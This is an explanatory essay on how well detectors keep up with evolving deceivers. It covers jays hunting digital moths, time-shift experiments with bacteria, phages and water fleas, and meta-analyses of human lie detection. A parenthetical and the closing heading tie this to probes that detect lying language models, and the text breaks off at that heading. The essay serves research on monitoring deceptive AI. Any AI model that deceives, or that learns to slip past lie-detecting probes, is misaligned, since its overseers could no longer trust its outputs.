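We can use these figures to estimate roughly how hunting changes the prey. Suppose a population contains 100 conspicuous moths, of which jays find 92, and 100 cryptic ones, of which they find 76. If each overlooked moth is 2.5 times as likely as a found one to be chosen as a parent, the conspicuous moths have a total weight of 8 × 2.5 + 92 = 112, and the cryptic ones have 24 × 2.5 + 76 = 136. Cryptic moths therefore make up 136/248, or 55%, of the parents. If offspring were just like their parents and the jays never changed,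 cryptic moths would make up 87% of the population after ten generations. The jays would then find 78% of the moths, down from 84%, even though their ability had not declined.

In the experiment, inheritance was less exact and the jays could learn. The moths still became harder to find and nearly twice as varied:

| Measure | Starting population | Average of last five generations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
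| Crypticity | 0.47 | 0.60 | 29% |
| Variety in appearance | 0.27 | 0.53 | 95% |

The moths would have changed somewhat even without jays, because the starting moths were slightly less cryptic than those random mutation tends to produce. Bond and Kamil therefore simulated 200 control lines in which every moth had the same chance of breeding. All three lines hunted by jays ended up more cryptic than these controls, and two of the three ended up more varied.

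In a second set of 200 control lines, selection favoured cryptic moths about as strongly as the jays did on average, but ignored how common each pattern was. These moths became even more cryptic than the ones the jays hunted, but less varied. Searching images probably explain the difference. A predator that has recently found one kind of prey tends to look for its features and overlook prey that look different. The jays were more likely to miss a highly cryptic moth if it looked unlike the last moth they had found, but this made no detectable difference for conspicuous moths. Rare patterns could therefore persist even if they were only moderately cryptic.

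### A steady score against changing prey

The jays' average accuracy stayed almost constant within each line, apart from a regular rise and fall over about ten generations. Anyone who followed only this score would have seen little sign that the moths were changing. But the first day's score came from moths with an average crypticity of 0.47, and that population was long gone by the end of the run because the moths that the jays found easily were the least likely to have offspring.

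The score held up because the jays changed too. They found cryptic moths more accurately and quickly when the rest of the population was also cryptic, which suggests that they adjusted their searching to the average difficulty. Their accuracy also rose from one line to the next, even though each line began with the same moths. The early score therefore predicted the later one well, but only for jays that kept hunting and adjusting. It would have been a poor predictor of how the jays, with only their first-day skills, would have done against the moths they faced on the hundredth day.

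Measuring that directly requires keeping the predators fixed while changing the prey. This is hard with real jays, which can't unlearn what they know, but simulated predators can be saved and reused. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) reports a computer simulation in which predators and prey evolved together and both improved. Predators from the middle of a run attacked the earliest prey most often and the latest prey least often. Later predators hunted prey from the middle of the run better than earlier predators did.

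Predators can't always keep up with changes in their prey. In an earlier experiment with moths of fixed appearance, Bond and Kamil added a new type that was so well camouflaged and so different from the other types that jays found few of them. It drove every other type to extinction. The jays' skill at finding the old types had contributed to this, but it was no use once those types were gone.

### When searchers learn faster than prey improve

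Human volunteers can replace the jays as predators. In *CamoEvo*, Hancock and Troscianko (2022) asked volunteers to find camouflaged triangles in photographs of scrubland, leaf litter and spring vegetation. Each population had 24 triangles, and after every round the third that took longest to find survived and bred. Over 15 generations, search times rose significantly on all three backgrounds, though more slowly on vegetation. The volunteers were probably also getting better with practice, so the rise may understate how much the camouflage improved.

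Wild birds produced weaker results. Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024), in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, put printed shells with food underneath on trays of gravel, four to a tray, and bred from the two that birds attacked last. Carrion crows hunted the prey in a first run of 11 generations, and a robin did most of the hunting in a second run of 16. In one of the two populations that the crows hunted, the difference in brightness between shells and gravel fell from 7.07 to 3.47, on a scale where birds can detect differences of about 1 to 3. The difference in colour fell only from 10.28 to 9.32, so the shells remained conspicuous. In the other population, on gravel with furrows, both differences grew slightly.

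To find out why, Briolat and colleagues repeated the task on screens with 12 human volunteers. Half searched for targets that began with colours found in the gravel, and these targets steadily came to match the gravel better and became harder to find. The rest searched for targets with the same wide range of colours as the shells. Some of these populations became better camouflaged and others more conspicuous, and overall they changed no differently from simulated populations in which survival was random. The researchers concluded that the volunteers had learned faster than the targets evolved.

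Catching deceivers therefore doesn't always produce better ones. The program always bred from half of the targets, however easily people found them. If all the targets in a picture were obvious, the order in which people clicked on them may have depended more on position than on camouflage, so the survivors were hardly better than the rest. When some targets already nearly matched the background, people's mistakes favoured better camouflage. An early detection score may stay accurate for longer if every deceiver starts out crude, but 16 generations are too few to show whether the wide-ranging targets would eventually have improved.

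### Trained birds and artificial prey

The birds in these experiments had unusually good conditions. The great tits could compare dozens of insects side by side, had weeks of practice and never got stung, so their ability to separate a 75% mimic from a wasp is closer to an upper limit than to what a hungry tit would do with a single insect flying past. Bond and Kamil's jays had to reach at least 70% accuracy before the experiment began, and Briolat and colleagues note that training for such work can take up to eight months. Even so, two of the four jays were consistently better than the others, so the exact course of the moths' evolution may have depended considerably on individual birds.

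Printed insects also lack the movement, sound and smell of real ones, any of which might expose a mimic or make it more convincing. Taylor and colleagues tested whether tits trained on printed insects would respond similarly to real, dead ones. The birds opened printed flies first and real flies next, and left printed and real wasps until last. They evidently noticed a difference between printed and real flies, but still applied what they had learned. The digital moths were even less natural. They had no colour, and the program restored their population to 200 every day, however many the jays had caught.

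The jay experiment also let only the moths evolve. Each line of moths went through 100 generations, while the same four birds hunted them throughout and could improve only by learning. Wild predators can evolve too, though usually more slowly than shorter-lived prey.

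## Bacteria and water fleas tested against past and future parasites

Bacteria and viruses survive freezing, so researchers can test an early defender against much later attackers, which was impossible with jays. They let a host and its parasite evolve together and freeze samples of both at intervals. Later they thaw hosts from one date and expose them to parasites frozen before, on and after that date. Biologists call this a time-shift experiment. *Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution* (Brockhurst, 2010) compares the frozen samples to a living fossil record.

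This is the most direct known test of transfer. The host stays the same, and the later parasites evolved against its descendants, so nobody has to guess what a better attacker would look like. Someone at the time could have measured how the host did against past and contemporary parasites, and would have wanted to predict how it would do against future ones.

Later parasites might do better only because they have adapted to life in a test tube. To check for this, some researchers also evolve each species alone and run the same tests on those samples, as in *Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community*, a study of two competing soil bacteria.

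### Recognition without an observer

Many time-shift experiments use bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage uses its tail fibres to attach to molecules on the surface of a bacterium, then injects its genome. The cell makes copies of the phage until they burst out and kill it. Bacteria can become resistant through mutations that change these molecules so the phage can no longer attach.

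Infection here depends on molecular recognition. A phage has to fit the bacterium's surface, but it doesn't mimic something harmless, and the bacterium doesn't inspect it and decide. The calculations that worked for cuckoo hosts and predators don't apply, because there is no score, no threshold and no real equivalent of a false alarm. A bacterium also doesn't grow stricter after encountering an obvious intruder, the way a robin does. In these experiments, resistance spreads because resistant cells leave more descendants.

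Some of the earlier reasoning still applies because it requires only a record of which defenders resisted which attackers. This includes the reasoning about whether later attackers are harder to resist than earlier ones, and whether resisting one attacker predicts resisting another. The idea that a defence can do its owner more harm than good also applies, since resistance to phages can slow a bacterium's growth.

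### Bacteria and a virus in test tubes

In 2002, Buckling and Rainey reported an experiment in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved together with a phage in test tubes. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) summarises the results. The bacteria resisted earlier phages best, phages from their own time less well and later phages worst. This order held whether the phages came from about 14 bacterial generations away or from much further.

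Brockhurst describes a similar experiment that also ran the test in reverse. His team froze samples every two days for several weeks. When they held the phages constant and changed the bacteria, later bacteria almost always resisted better than earlier ones. The phages had escalated too. A series of mutations had shortened their tail-fibre proteins, which presumably let the phages attach deeper in the bacterium's surface molecules.

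Frozen bacteria therefore resisted later phages less well than their record against past and contemporary phages suggested. This drop was predictable, at least over a few weeks, but its size was not, because it depended on how much the phages went on to evolve.

The researchers also tested bacteria against phages from other test tubes, taken at the same point in time. Bacteria were more resistant to phages from their own tube than to phages from other tubes. The outside phages had been evolving for just as long, so they were unfamiliar to the bacteria but no more advanced. Gandon and colleagues suggest that different populations may reach similar levels of resistance and infectivity through different genes. So a single scale of strength doesn't fully describe the attackers, even during an escalation.

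### Water fleas hatched from pond mud

Water fleas are small freshwater crustaceans whose dormant eggs can survive for decades in sediment. The spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that lives in water fleas and castrates them, can also survive that long. Infection also depends on a molecular fit here, because swallowed spores have to attach to cells in the flea's oesophagus, as *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring* explains.

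In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into two-centimetre layers, each holding two to four years of sediment. They hatched water fleas and revived parasites from each layer, then exposed the fleas to parasites from the layer below, their own layer and the layer above.

| Parasites from | Water fleas infected | Water fleas not infected |
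|---|---|---|
| Layer below (past) | 55% | 45% |
| Same layer (contemporary) | 65% | 35% |
| Layer above (future) | 57% | 43% |

Parasites from the fleas' own time were the best at infecting them, and later parasites were hardly better than earlier ones. The researchers think the parasites kept adapting to whichever types of flea were common. As the fleas changed, the parasites lost some of their ability to infect the older types.

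The differences are modest and the evidence for them is mixed. Contemporary parasites infected more fleas than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons, and more than future ones in 11 of 13, but the overall effect of the time shift was of borderline statistical significance. The effect was clear in the first core, where the researchers took three parasite samples per layer, and absent in the second, where they took one per layer. They suspect that a single sample does not represent its layer well because parasites from the same layer vary so much.

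The parasites' success at infecting fleas from their own time showed no upward or downward trend over the decades covered by the mud. Over the same period, the parasite became more harmful. Newer samples produced more spores in each infected flea and reduced its number of offspring further.

### How the length of the time shift changes the answer

The bacteria in test tubes appear to show escalation, while the water fleas appear to show fluctuation, in which different types of host and parasite become common and then rare. But a fluctuating system can look like an escalating one if the samples are taken too close together in time. Gandon and colleagues show why with a simple model.

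Suppose there are two types of host and two types of parasite, and each parasite infects only the matching host. The share of each type rises and falls in a regular wave, and the parasites follow the hosts with a delay. Let a be the distance that the shares swing above and below 50%, L the delay as a fraction of a full cycle, and s the time shift, also as a fraction of a cycle (negative for parasites from the past). The average share of hosts infected is then

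1/2 + a² × cos(2π(s − L)).

With a = 0.4, so that each type swings between 10% and 90%, and a delay of an eighth of a cycle, three researchers who chose different time shifts would get these results:

| Time shift | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of a cycle | 50% | 61% | 66% |
| Half a cycle | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| A full cycle | 61% | 61% | 61% |

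All three researchers would have studied the same hosts and parasites, but the first would report escalation, the second would report the pattern found in the water fleas, and the third would conclude that nothing had changed. In this model, a defender's results against recent attackers are of little use for predicting its results against attackers from the distant past or future unless one knows the length of the cycle.

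Contemporary parasites can do best only if they trail the hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues infer that the water fleas' parasite adapts faster than its host, perhaps because it has shorter generations or more genetic variation. Decaestecker and colleagues attributed the peak at contemporary parasites partly to pooling many generations in one layer of mud. Gandon and colleagues disagree, because in the simpler model pooling only flattens the wave, and the length of the time shift determines which parasites do best.

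Buckling and Rainey's longer time shifts make escalation the better explanation for their results. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, studied the same kind of bacterium and phage, using infection tests and changes in the phage's tail-fibre gene. They found that escalation slowed over time, apparently because broad resistance and broad infectivity became more harmful to the bacteria and phages that had them. Fluctuation, which had been present throughout, became more important. A forecast based on the first weeks would have wrongly predicted that later phages would grow steadily more dangerous, when they increasingly differed from earlier phages without being more dangerous.

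Conditions in the test tube also affect which pattern appears. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (2014), Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found that more nutrients moved bacteria and phages from fluctuation towards escalation, probably because broad resistance is less of a burden to well-fed bacteria. In another experiment, escalation occurred only in shaken cultures, presumably because shaking brings bacteria and phages into contact more often.

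The effect of having several kinds of attacker is less clear. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared bacteria that evolved with one type of phage and bacteria that evolved with two, and found that the greater variety held the arms race back. Betts and others (2018) found the reverse. In their experiment, bacteria switched from fluctuation to escalation as the variety of phages increased.

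### Do defenders keep their resistance to old attackers?

If defences only accumulate, a host that resists today's parasites should resist yesterday's too. If hosts replace one defence with another, it may not.

In *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere*, Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues (2021) looked for both possibilities outside the laboratory. They collected leaves from the same eight horse chestnut trees in each of four years and isolated 3,072 bacteria from the leaves. They exposed each bacterium to phages collected from its own tree in each of the four years, for a total of 12,288 tests.

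Bacteria from the last two years tended to resist phages from earlier years better than contemporary or later ones, as escalation predicts. But phages from those two years infected bacteria from the distant past less well than bacteria of their own time, as fluctuation predicts. The bacteria had apparently kept their old resistance while the phages had lost some of their old infectivity. The recent phages were therefore not simply stronger versions of the early ones, and a bacterium they could infect was not necessarily easier to infect in general than one they couldn't.

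Old phages may lose infectivity in storage, which would make bacteria look more resistant to past phages than they were. The researchers got similar results for resistance when they left out the oldest phages, and an earlier study within a single season had found that stored phages still infected bacteria from the same month. A bigger limitation is that only 163 of the bacteria (5.3%) were susceptible to any phage, so the comparisons rest on few infections. The leaves also held many species of bacteria, and the mix of species may have changed from year to year.

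A defender can also resist a new attacker but not an old one. Gandon and colleagues describe a man with chronic hepatitis C whose doctors had kept samples of his blood and of the virus. His plasma from 1990, 13 years after he fell ill, neutralised neither the 1977 strain of the virus nor the 1990 strain. His plasma from a year later neutralised the 1990 strain but still not the 1977 strain. Testing that later plasma only against the 1990 strain would not have shown that it failed against the older one. This is only one patient, though, and antibodies change within a lifetime rather than over generations.

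### What a pass shows under nested and matching resistance

Escalation and fluctuation tend to go with different patterns in which defenders resist which attackers. Under escalation, resistance is often nested, meaning that any defender that resists a strong attacker also resists all the weaker ones. Here is a small example with five defenders and four attackers.

| Defender | Attacker 1 (weakest) | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 (strongest) |
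|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infected | Infected | Infected | Infected |
| B | Resists | Infected | Infected | Infected |
| C | Resists | Resists | Infected | Infected |
| D | Resists | Resists | Resists | Infected |
| E | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |

If a researcher picks one of these defenders at random, the chance that it resists attacker 4 is 1 in 5. Learning that it resists attacker 1 rules out only A and raises the chance to 1 in 4. Resisting attacker 2 raises it to 1 in 3, and resisting attacker 3 to 1 in 2. A pass against a weak attacker is therefore only slight evidence that the defender resists attacker 4. A failure is far more informative, because a defender that can't resist attacker 1 can't resist attacker 4 either. The best single test uses the strongest attacker available, since a defender that passes it will also resist every weaker one.

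In a matching pattern, each defender resists only its own attacker.

| Defender | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Resists | Infected | Infected | Infected |
| B | Infected | Resists | Infected | Infected |
| C | Infected | Infected | Resists | Infected |
| D | Infected | Infected | Infected | Resists |

Each attacker here infects three of the four defenders, so none is stronger than another. The chance that a random defender resists attacker 4 starts at 1 in 4. If the defender resists attacker 1, it must be A, and the chance falls to zero. If it fails, the chance rises to 1 in 3. A defender that resists one attacker therefore fails against all the others, and only a test against attacker 4 can show in a single test that a defender resists it.

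Decaestecker and colleagues modelled their water fleas with a milder version, in which each type of parasite infects only the matching type of host. With four types of each, a random host has a 75% chance of resisting parasite 4. If it resists parasite 1, the chance falls to 67%. If parasite 1 infects it, the host is certain to resist parasite 4. Passing a test against parasite 1 therefore still makes a host less likely to resist parasite 4, but the difference is so small that the test is close to useless as a forecast.

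### How often resistance is nested

Flores and colleagues collected 38 real tables of this kind for bacteria and phages in 2011, and *Phage–Bacteria Infection Networks* (Flores García, 2014) describes the analysis. The tables covered 1,009 bacteria, 502 phages and almost 12,000 tests of whether a particular phage could infect a particular bacterium. They came from natural communities, evolution experiments and laboratory collections. A strong phage in these tables is one that infects many of the bacteria.

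The researchers compared each table with random tables of the same size and overall chance of infection. Resistance was significantly more nested than in the random tables in 27 of the 38 (71%), and significantly less nested in none. They also looked for modules, which are blocks of phages that infect the same block of bacteria and few others. Only 6 tables were significantly modular, and none had the strict one-to-one pattern in which each phage infects a single host.

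This suggests that resistance to a strong phage is usually good evidence of resistance to weaker ones. A table can be significantly nested but far from perfectly nested. *Ecological ubiquity and phylogeny drive nestedness in phages–bacteria networks* describes a table of 44 strains of a plant bacterium and 23 phages as strongly nested, though it scored 0.48 and 0.44 on two measures with a maximum of 1.

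Most of the 38 tables also covered closely related bacteria, often strains of one species. To examine a more varied set, Flores García analysed a much larger table of 286 marine bacteria and 215 phages from many places. Only 2.2% of the possible pairs led to infection. The table as a whole was modular, with 49 blocks, but the largest blocks again showed the nested pattern. Someone who knew that a bacterium resisted the strongest phage in its block could predict its results against the other phages there, but would have much less basis for predicting its results against phages that attack other blocks.

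Later work supports this mixture. *Resolving the structure of phage–bacteria interactions in the context of natural diversity* examined 248 phages and 279 marine bacteria. Modularity was 0.73, against an average of 0.44 in random tables. Nestedness was 0.030, against 0.023. That difference is not due to chance, but it is too small to help much with prediction. *A Phylogenetic Host‐Range Index Reveals Ecological Constraints in Phage Specialisation and Virulence* found three blocks and a weak nested pattern among phages from Mauritius.

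Variety doesn't always produce blocks, however. The researchers who studied the plant bacterium had expected blocks, because their phages belonged to 13 genera and their bacteria to four distinct groups, but they found nesting. The pattern can even differ between samples of one species. *Bacteria–phage infection network structure and genomic defence system content predict efficacy* reports tests of six phages on 900 *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* bacteria from the lungs of ten patients, and the structure of the table varied from patient to patient. Assuming either pattern for a new set of defenders would be risky without testing some of them against several attackers.

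According to *The interplay between ecological networks drives host-plasmid community dynamics*, networks of bacteria and viruses evolve nestedness under escalation but not under fluctuation. A nested table therefore suggests past escalation, but the next attacker may not fit the same order, as Hall and colleagues' slowing arms race suggests.

*Understanding Bacteriophage Specificity in Natural Microbial Communities* points out that researchers can measure how specialised a phage is only against bacteria they can grow, and that a different set of bacteria might give a different answer. Some phages infect bacteria from several genera but fail against particular strains within one of those genera, so a phage could look strong in one table and weak in another, depending on which strains were tested.

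No table can include an attacker that has not evolved yet. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can become resistant to a phage called lambda by losing LamB, the surface protein to which the phage binds. This should protect it from every lambda phage that depends on LamB, however well the phage binds to it. But lambda can evolve to bind to a different surface protein, OmpF. The Microbiology Society's *Unravelling a muti-layered molecular arms race* describes a second defense, deeper in the cell. The bacteria lost two inner proteins that lambda normally uses to get its genome inside, which stopped the ancestral phage. Evolved phages got in anyway, by a route the researchers had not yet identified.

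## Human lie detection and the few people who lie badly

A person can make up a lie in seconds, whereas phages may need many generations to get past a new defence. Some people lie much better than others, so researchers can show the same judges good and bad liars within an hour. In the usual experiment, speakers make short statements on video, half true and half false, and judges, mostly students, say whether each speaker was lying. The researchers know which statements are false, so they can count both the lies judges miss and the honest statements judges wrongly doubt.

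### Slightly better than guessing

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. The judges had no special training or equipment and did not know the speakers. On average they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the reports that allowed separate counts for truths and lies, judges recognised 61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies. They therefore missed about 52% of lies and wrongly flagged about 39% of truths. The separation (d′) between lies and truths was only 0.24, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 57% if the scores are normally distributed.

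Accuracy at detecting lies varies less between studies than most results in psychology. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged more than 60%, and the best averaged 73%. After Bond and DePaulo allowed for sampling error, the standard deviation between studies was about 4.5 percentage points. Groups that caught more lies also tended to doubt more truths, so they differed more in suspicion than in their ability to tell lies from truths.

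The 54% figure depends on half the statements being lies. If only 10% were lies, the same judges would be right 60% of the time, because they are better at recognising truths than lies. But only 12% of their accusations would be correct.

### Liars differ more than judges do

A few judges could be excellent even if average accuracy is only 54%. Bond and DePaulo looked for such differences in a second meta-analysis (2008), which covered 247 samples with 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, report that it found almost no sign of lasting differences in skill. Judges who were good at recognising lies were no better than others at recognising truths. Speakers varied much more in how easy they were to judge, with a standard deviation about seven times that among judges.

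Law and colleagues thought the speakers' words might obscure differences in skill between judges, so they asked English-speaking students to judge whether people speaking German were lying. They still found no reliable differences, either among these students or among native German speakers in a second study.

A large experiment by Masip and others shows that people differ little in how accurately they detect lies. Fifty students each answered eight questions on topics such as their favourite holiday destination, lying in about half of their answers, and then judged one another. This produced 19,348 usable judgments, nearly 400 per judge. The average judge was right 55% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 2.5 points among equally skilled judges. The accuracy with which speakers were judged had a standard deviation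 of 8 points, far more than chance would produce.

### How a few bad liars could produce the whole result

In 2010, the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in *Deception and Deception Detection* that a small proportion of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away. In his account, they raise the accuracy of lie detection above chance, but not by much, because most people lie fairly well.

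Suppose that half of all statements are lies, that judges always catch a share p of liars, and that they guess evenly about everyone else. They then recognise half of the truths. Among the lies, they catch all of the share p and half of the rest, which makes p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2. Averaging the results for truths and lies gives

accuracy = 0.5 + p/4.

For judges to reach 54% accuracy, 16% of liars have to be transparent. If a researcher replaced them with ordinary liars, the same judges would score 50%.

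Real judges tend to believe people, so they don't guess evenly between truth and lie. If b is the share of statements they believe when the speaker isn't a transparent liar, their accuracy is 0.5 + pb/2. Judges recognised 61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies, which gives a b of 0.613 and puts p, the share of liars who are transparent, at about 14.5%.

| | Judges who guess evenly | Judges who tend to believe |
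|---|---|---|
| Transparent liars among all liars | 16% | 14.5% |
| Truths recognised | 50% | 61% |
| Lies caught | 58% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| Lies caught without transparent liars | 50% | 39% |
| Overall accuracy without transparent liars | 50% | 50% |

In the last two rows, the judges accuse liars and honest people at the same rate. They catch 39% of lies only because they judge 39% of all statements to be lies.

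The formula shows only that a few bad liars could account for the result. Judges would also average about 54% if every liar gave the same faint sign, with a d′ of 0.24, and removing a sixth of the liars would then not change their accuracy. The large differences between speakers count against that alternative. Under the simple formula, judges in the experiment by Masip and others would be 75% accurate on 16% of speakers and 50% accurate on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 9 points. The observed figure of 8 is close, but a smooth range from good to bad liars could also produce it.

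In *Can you spot a liar?* (2018), Williams, Nicholson and colleagues tested 216 students on 20 video clips of people denying that they had cheated in an experiment. Half of the speakers were lying. Earlier judges had found ten easy to read and the other ten hard. One of the easy ones, asked whether he was telling the truth, answered "no" and then corrected himself. Another said "I guess no" when asked whether any cheating had occurred.

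On a scale where zero is chance, the students scored 0.71 for the easy speakers and −0.14 for the hard ones. Their overall score was 0.28, far from the score for either group. Because Williams and colleagues chose the clips for this contrast, the experiment can't show how common transparent liars are, but it does show that people who are easy for one group of judges to read are also easy for another. Judges did worse than chance on the hard speakers, so something about those speakers misled them, whereas the formula assumes that judges merely guess about such speakers.

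### Honest faces and dishonest ones

Levine and others identified what misleads judges by comparing speakers whom people usually believed with those they usually doubted. According to *Deception detection research*, Graham's review for philosophers, they found that people believe speakers who seem confident, friendly and involved and who give plausible explanations, and doubt those who hesitate, fidget, avoid eye contact or sound uncertain. For many speakers, demeanour has little to do with whether they are lying. Judges do very well with honest people who look honest and liars who look dishonest, and very badly when appearance and honesty don't match.

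Better knowledge of body language would not help much. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away, but a meta-analysis found that eye contact is unrelated to lying. A few signs, such as a higher voice, may be real but are too slight to identify a liar. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), Hartwig and Bond concluded that people fail mainly because the signs are weak, not because they watch the wrong ones. They expected that increasing the differences between how liars and honest people behave would help more than teaching judges what to look for.

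*To Catch a Liar* (National Communication Association, 2009) describes an experiment on people who had just watched *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a psychologist who solves crimes by reading nonverbal behaviour. These viewers caught no more lies than other people but more often disbelieved honest speakers, apparently because the programme had made them more suspicious.

### How many different liars a study needs

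If a few transparent liars produce most of the success, a study's result will depend on how many of them it includes. With p at 16%, a study that uses four liars has a 50% chance of including no transparent ones, and its judges should then score about 50%. It has a 38% chance of including exactly one, which would raise the expected score to 56%, and a 12% chance of including more, which would raise it to at least 62%. Recruiting more judges would not reduce this variation, because they would all watch the same four liars. With 20 liars, the chance of including no transparent ones falls to 3%.

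Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, measured this instability with the 19,348 judgments described above. They simulated thousands of small experiments by drawing speakers and judges at random from the data. These are the results for experiments with 1,000 judgments each:

| Speakers | Judges | Standard deviation of the result |
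|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.8 points |

The average was about 55% in every row, so a standard deviation of 6 points is larger than the advantage over guessing. Having a single judge also makes the result less stable, but not nearly as much as having a single speaker.

Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend that a lie detection study collect at least 500 judgments. To keep results within 10 points of the average, they recommend at least 20 speakers with 50 judges. The typical study in Bond and DePaulo's first meta-analysis had 16 speakers. The recommendations are based on one set of 50 students who told trivial lies, and they are meant for estimating an average accurately. To learn how judges do against the best liars, a researcher would need enough of those liars to study them separately.

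### Lies told on instruction

Critics object that laboratory lies aren't like real ones. The experimenter usually tells people to lie, and little happens to them if they fail. A liar with something to lose might be more nervous and therefore easier to catch. (Researchers who test detectors on language models that lie on instruction face a similar objection.)

Bond and DePaulo compared speakers who had a special reason to want to be believed with speakers who had none. Judges were right 53.9% of the time about the motivated speakers and 53.4% of the time about the others, with no detectable difference between the two. In 20 studies that varied motivation directly, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to detect. But motivated speakers also looked less honest when they were telling the truth, so nervousness is a poor guide to whether someone is lying.

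Levine's cheating experiments are a more direct answer to the objection, because the participants decided for themselves whether to lie. Graham describes the first version, in which 126 students played a trivia game for money, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, apparently because of an emergency, and the partner suggested looking at the answers. Thirty students cheated. When an interviewer later asked about it, 12 confessed and 18 lied. Those 18 had broken university rules in a federally funded study, so they had good reason to fear being caught.

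Another 127 students then watched recordings of some of the interviews. They correctly judged 56% of honest denials and 53% of dishonest ones, almost the same as for lies told on instruction. The formula for judges who tend to believe people again gives a share of transparent liars of about 16%, though that could mean as few as three people. Some speakers in Levine's experiments blushed bright red, laughed uncontrollably or failed to finish their sentences, and every judge caught them.

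People who cheat at trivia still risk much less than murderers do, but the meta-analyses also include lies by real criminal suspects. Graham reports that accuracy for high-stakes lies stays within a few points of 50%. So the claim that people are poor at catching lies by watching the speaker doesn't depend on trivial or instructed lies.

People who choose to lie may be harder to catch than people told to lie in experiments. People who know they lie badly have a reason to avoid lying, while people with an honest manner learn that they can get away with it. An experiment that instructs everyone to lie includes the bad liars who would otherwise have avoided it. If transparent liars made up 4% of those who choose to lie instead of 16%, the simple formula would give an accuracy of 51%. The cheating experiment shows no such drop, but it had too few liars to rule one out.

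### What judges might notice without saying so

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that explicit judgments understate what people notice. Calling someone a liar can damage a relationship and make the accuser look rash. They propose that people register lies unconsciously, and that this information reaches their conscious judgment mainly when being deceived would be worse for them than showing distrust.

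In one of the experiments they cite, people watched videos of liars and truth-tellers and later saw the speakers' faces too briefly to notice them consciously. They were then quicker to classify words about lying after a liar's face, and words about honesty after a truth-teller's. In another, people felt less comfortable after talking to a friend whom the researchers had told to lie, but did no better than chance when asked whether the friend had lied. Judges in some studies also did better when distracted or shown only a short clip.

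Reluctance to accuse can't by itself explain the low accuracy. It would raise the threshold for calling something a lie, but d′, which doesn't depend on that threshold, is also low. The theory therefore depends on its stronger claim, that judges have useful information in their minds that doesn't reach their judgments.

Levine (2019) replies in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical* that the evidence for this is weak. In two experiments that ten Brinke and others published in 2014, indirect measures had effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.27, while explicit judgments had −0.23 and −0.01 (guessing would score zero). But explicit judgments average about 0.40 in Bond and DePaulo's data. The indirect measures looked good because explicit judgments were unusually poor in these two experiments. Levine accepts that one series of experiments by Reinhard and others seemed to show a real advantage for less conscious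 judgment, but two later attempts to replicate it failed.

Researchers still disagree about whether people can detect lies unconsciously, though the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large ability. Even ten Brinke and colleagues, who argue that people can, expect unconscious reactions to be weaker when a lie contains few signs of deception. If they are right, intuition should also do worse against good liars than against bad ones.

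### Checking what people say

Outside the laboratory, people seldom discover lies by watching the speaker. Park and others asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered. According to Graham, the students discovered 32% of the lies through other people, 18% through physical evidence, 14% through confessions, 31% through a combination of methods and only 2% through the liar's behaviour. The exact shares mean little, because the students could not report lies they never discovered and may have forgotten some they saw through at once. A smaller Spanish study of police officers and members of the public found the same general pattern.

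Judges also do better in experiments when they can compare a statement with facts. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) summarises the results that Levine collected:

| What judges or interviewers had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Useful knowledge of the context | Up to 75% |
| Familiarity with the subject, such as events on their own campus | 69% |
| Expert questioning | Up to 77% |
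| Evidence that the interviewer held back until the suspect had spoken | 85% |

Knowing the speaker's motives can help even more. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who knew what incentive each speaker had to lie were almost always right, even though the speakers' behaviour hadn't revealed who was lying. But the researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, and motives outside the laboratory rarely predict it so well.

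More than two dozen experiments provide good evidence that facts and context help people detect lies, and there is a clear reason why they would. How much they help is less certain, because Levine's own group ran many of the experiments and the gain depends on how much the available facts reveal.

Accuracy also depends on the question. In the cheating interviews, judges were right half the time or less when the interviewer asked "Why should I believe you?", because the question caught honest students off guard and made them look guilty. Accuracy rose to 70% when the interviewer asked what the student's partner would say. Honest students knew the answer, while cheats had to guess whether their partner would expose them.

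But this question didn't expose every liar. The clips that Williams and colleagues used included it, and judges still did worse than chance on the speakers who were hard to read. Those judges could only watch the answer. An interviewer who also questioned the partner could compare the two accounts, and an honest manner wouldn't help a liar there, although two cheats who had agreed on a story might still pass.

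## Probes trained on simple lies by language models

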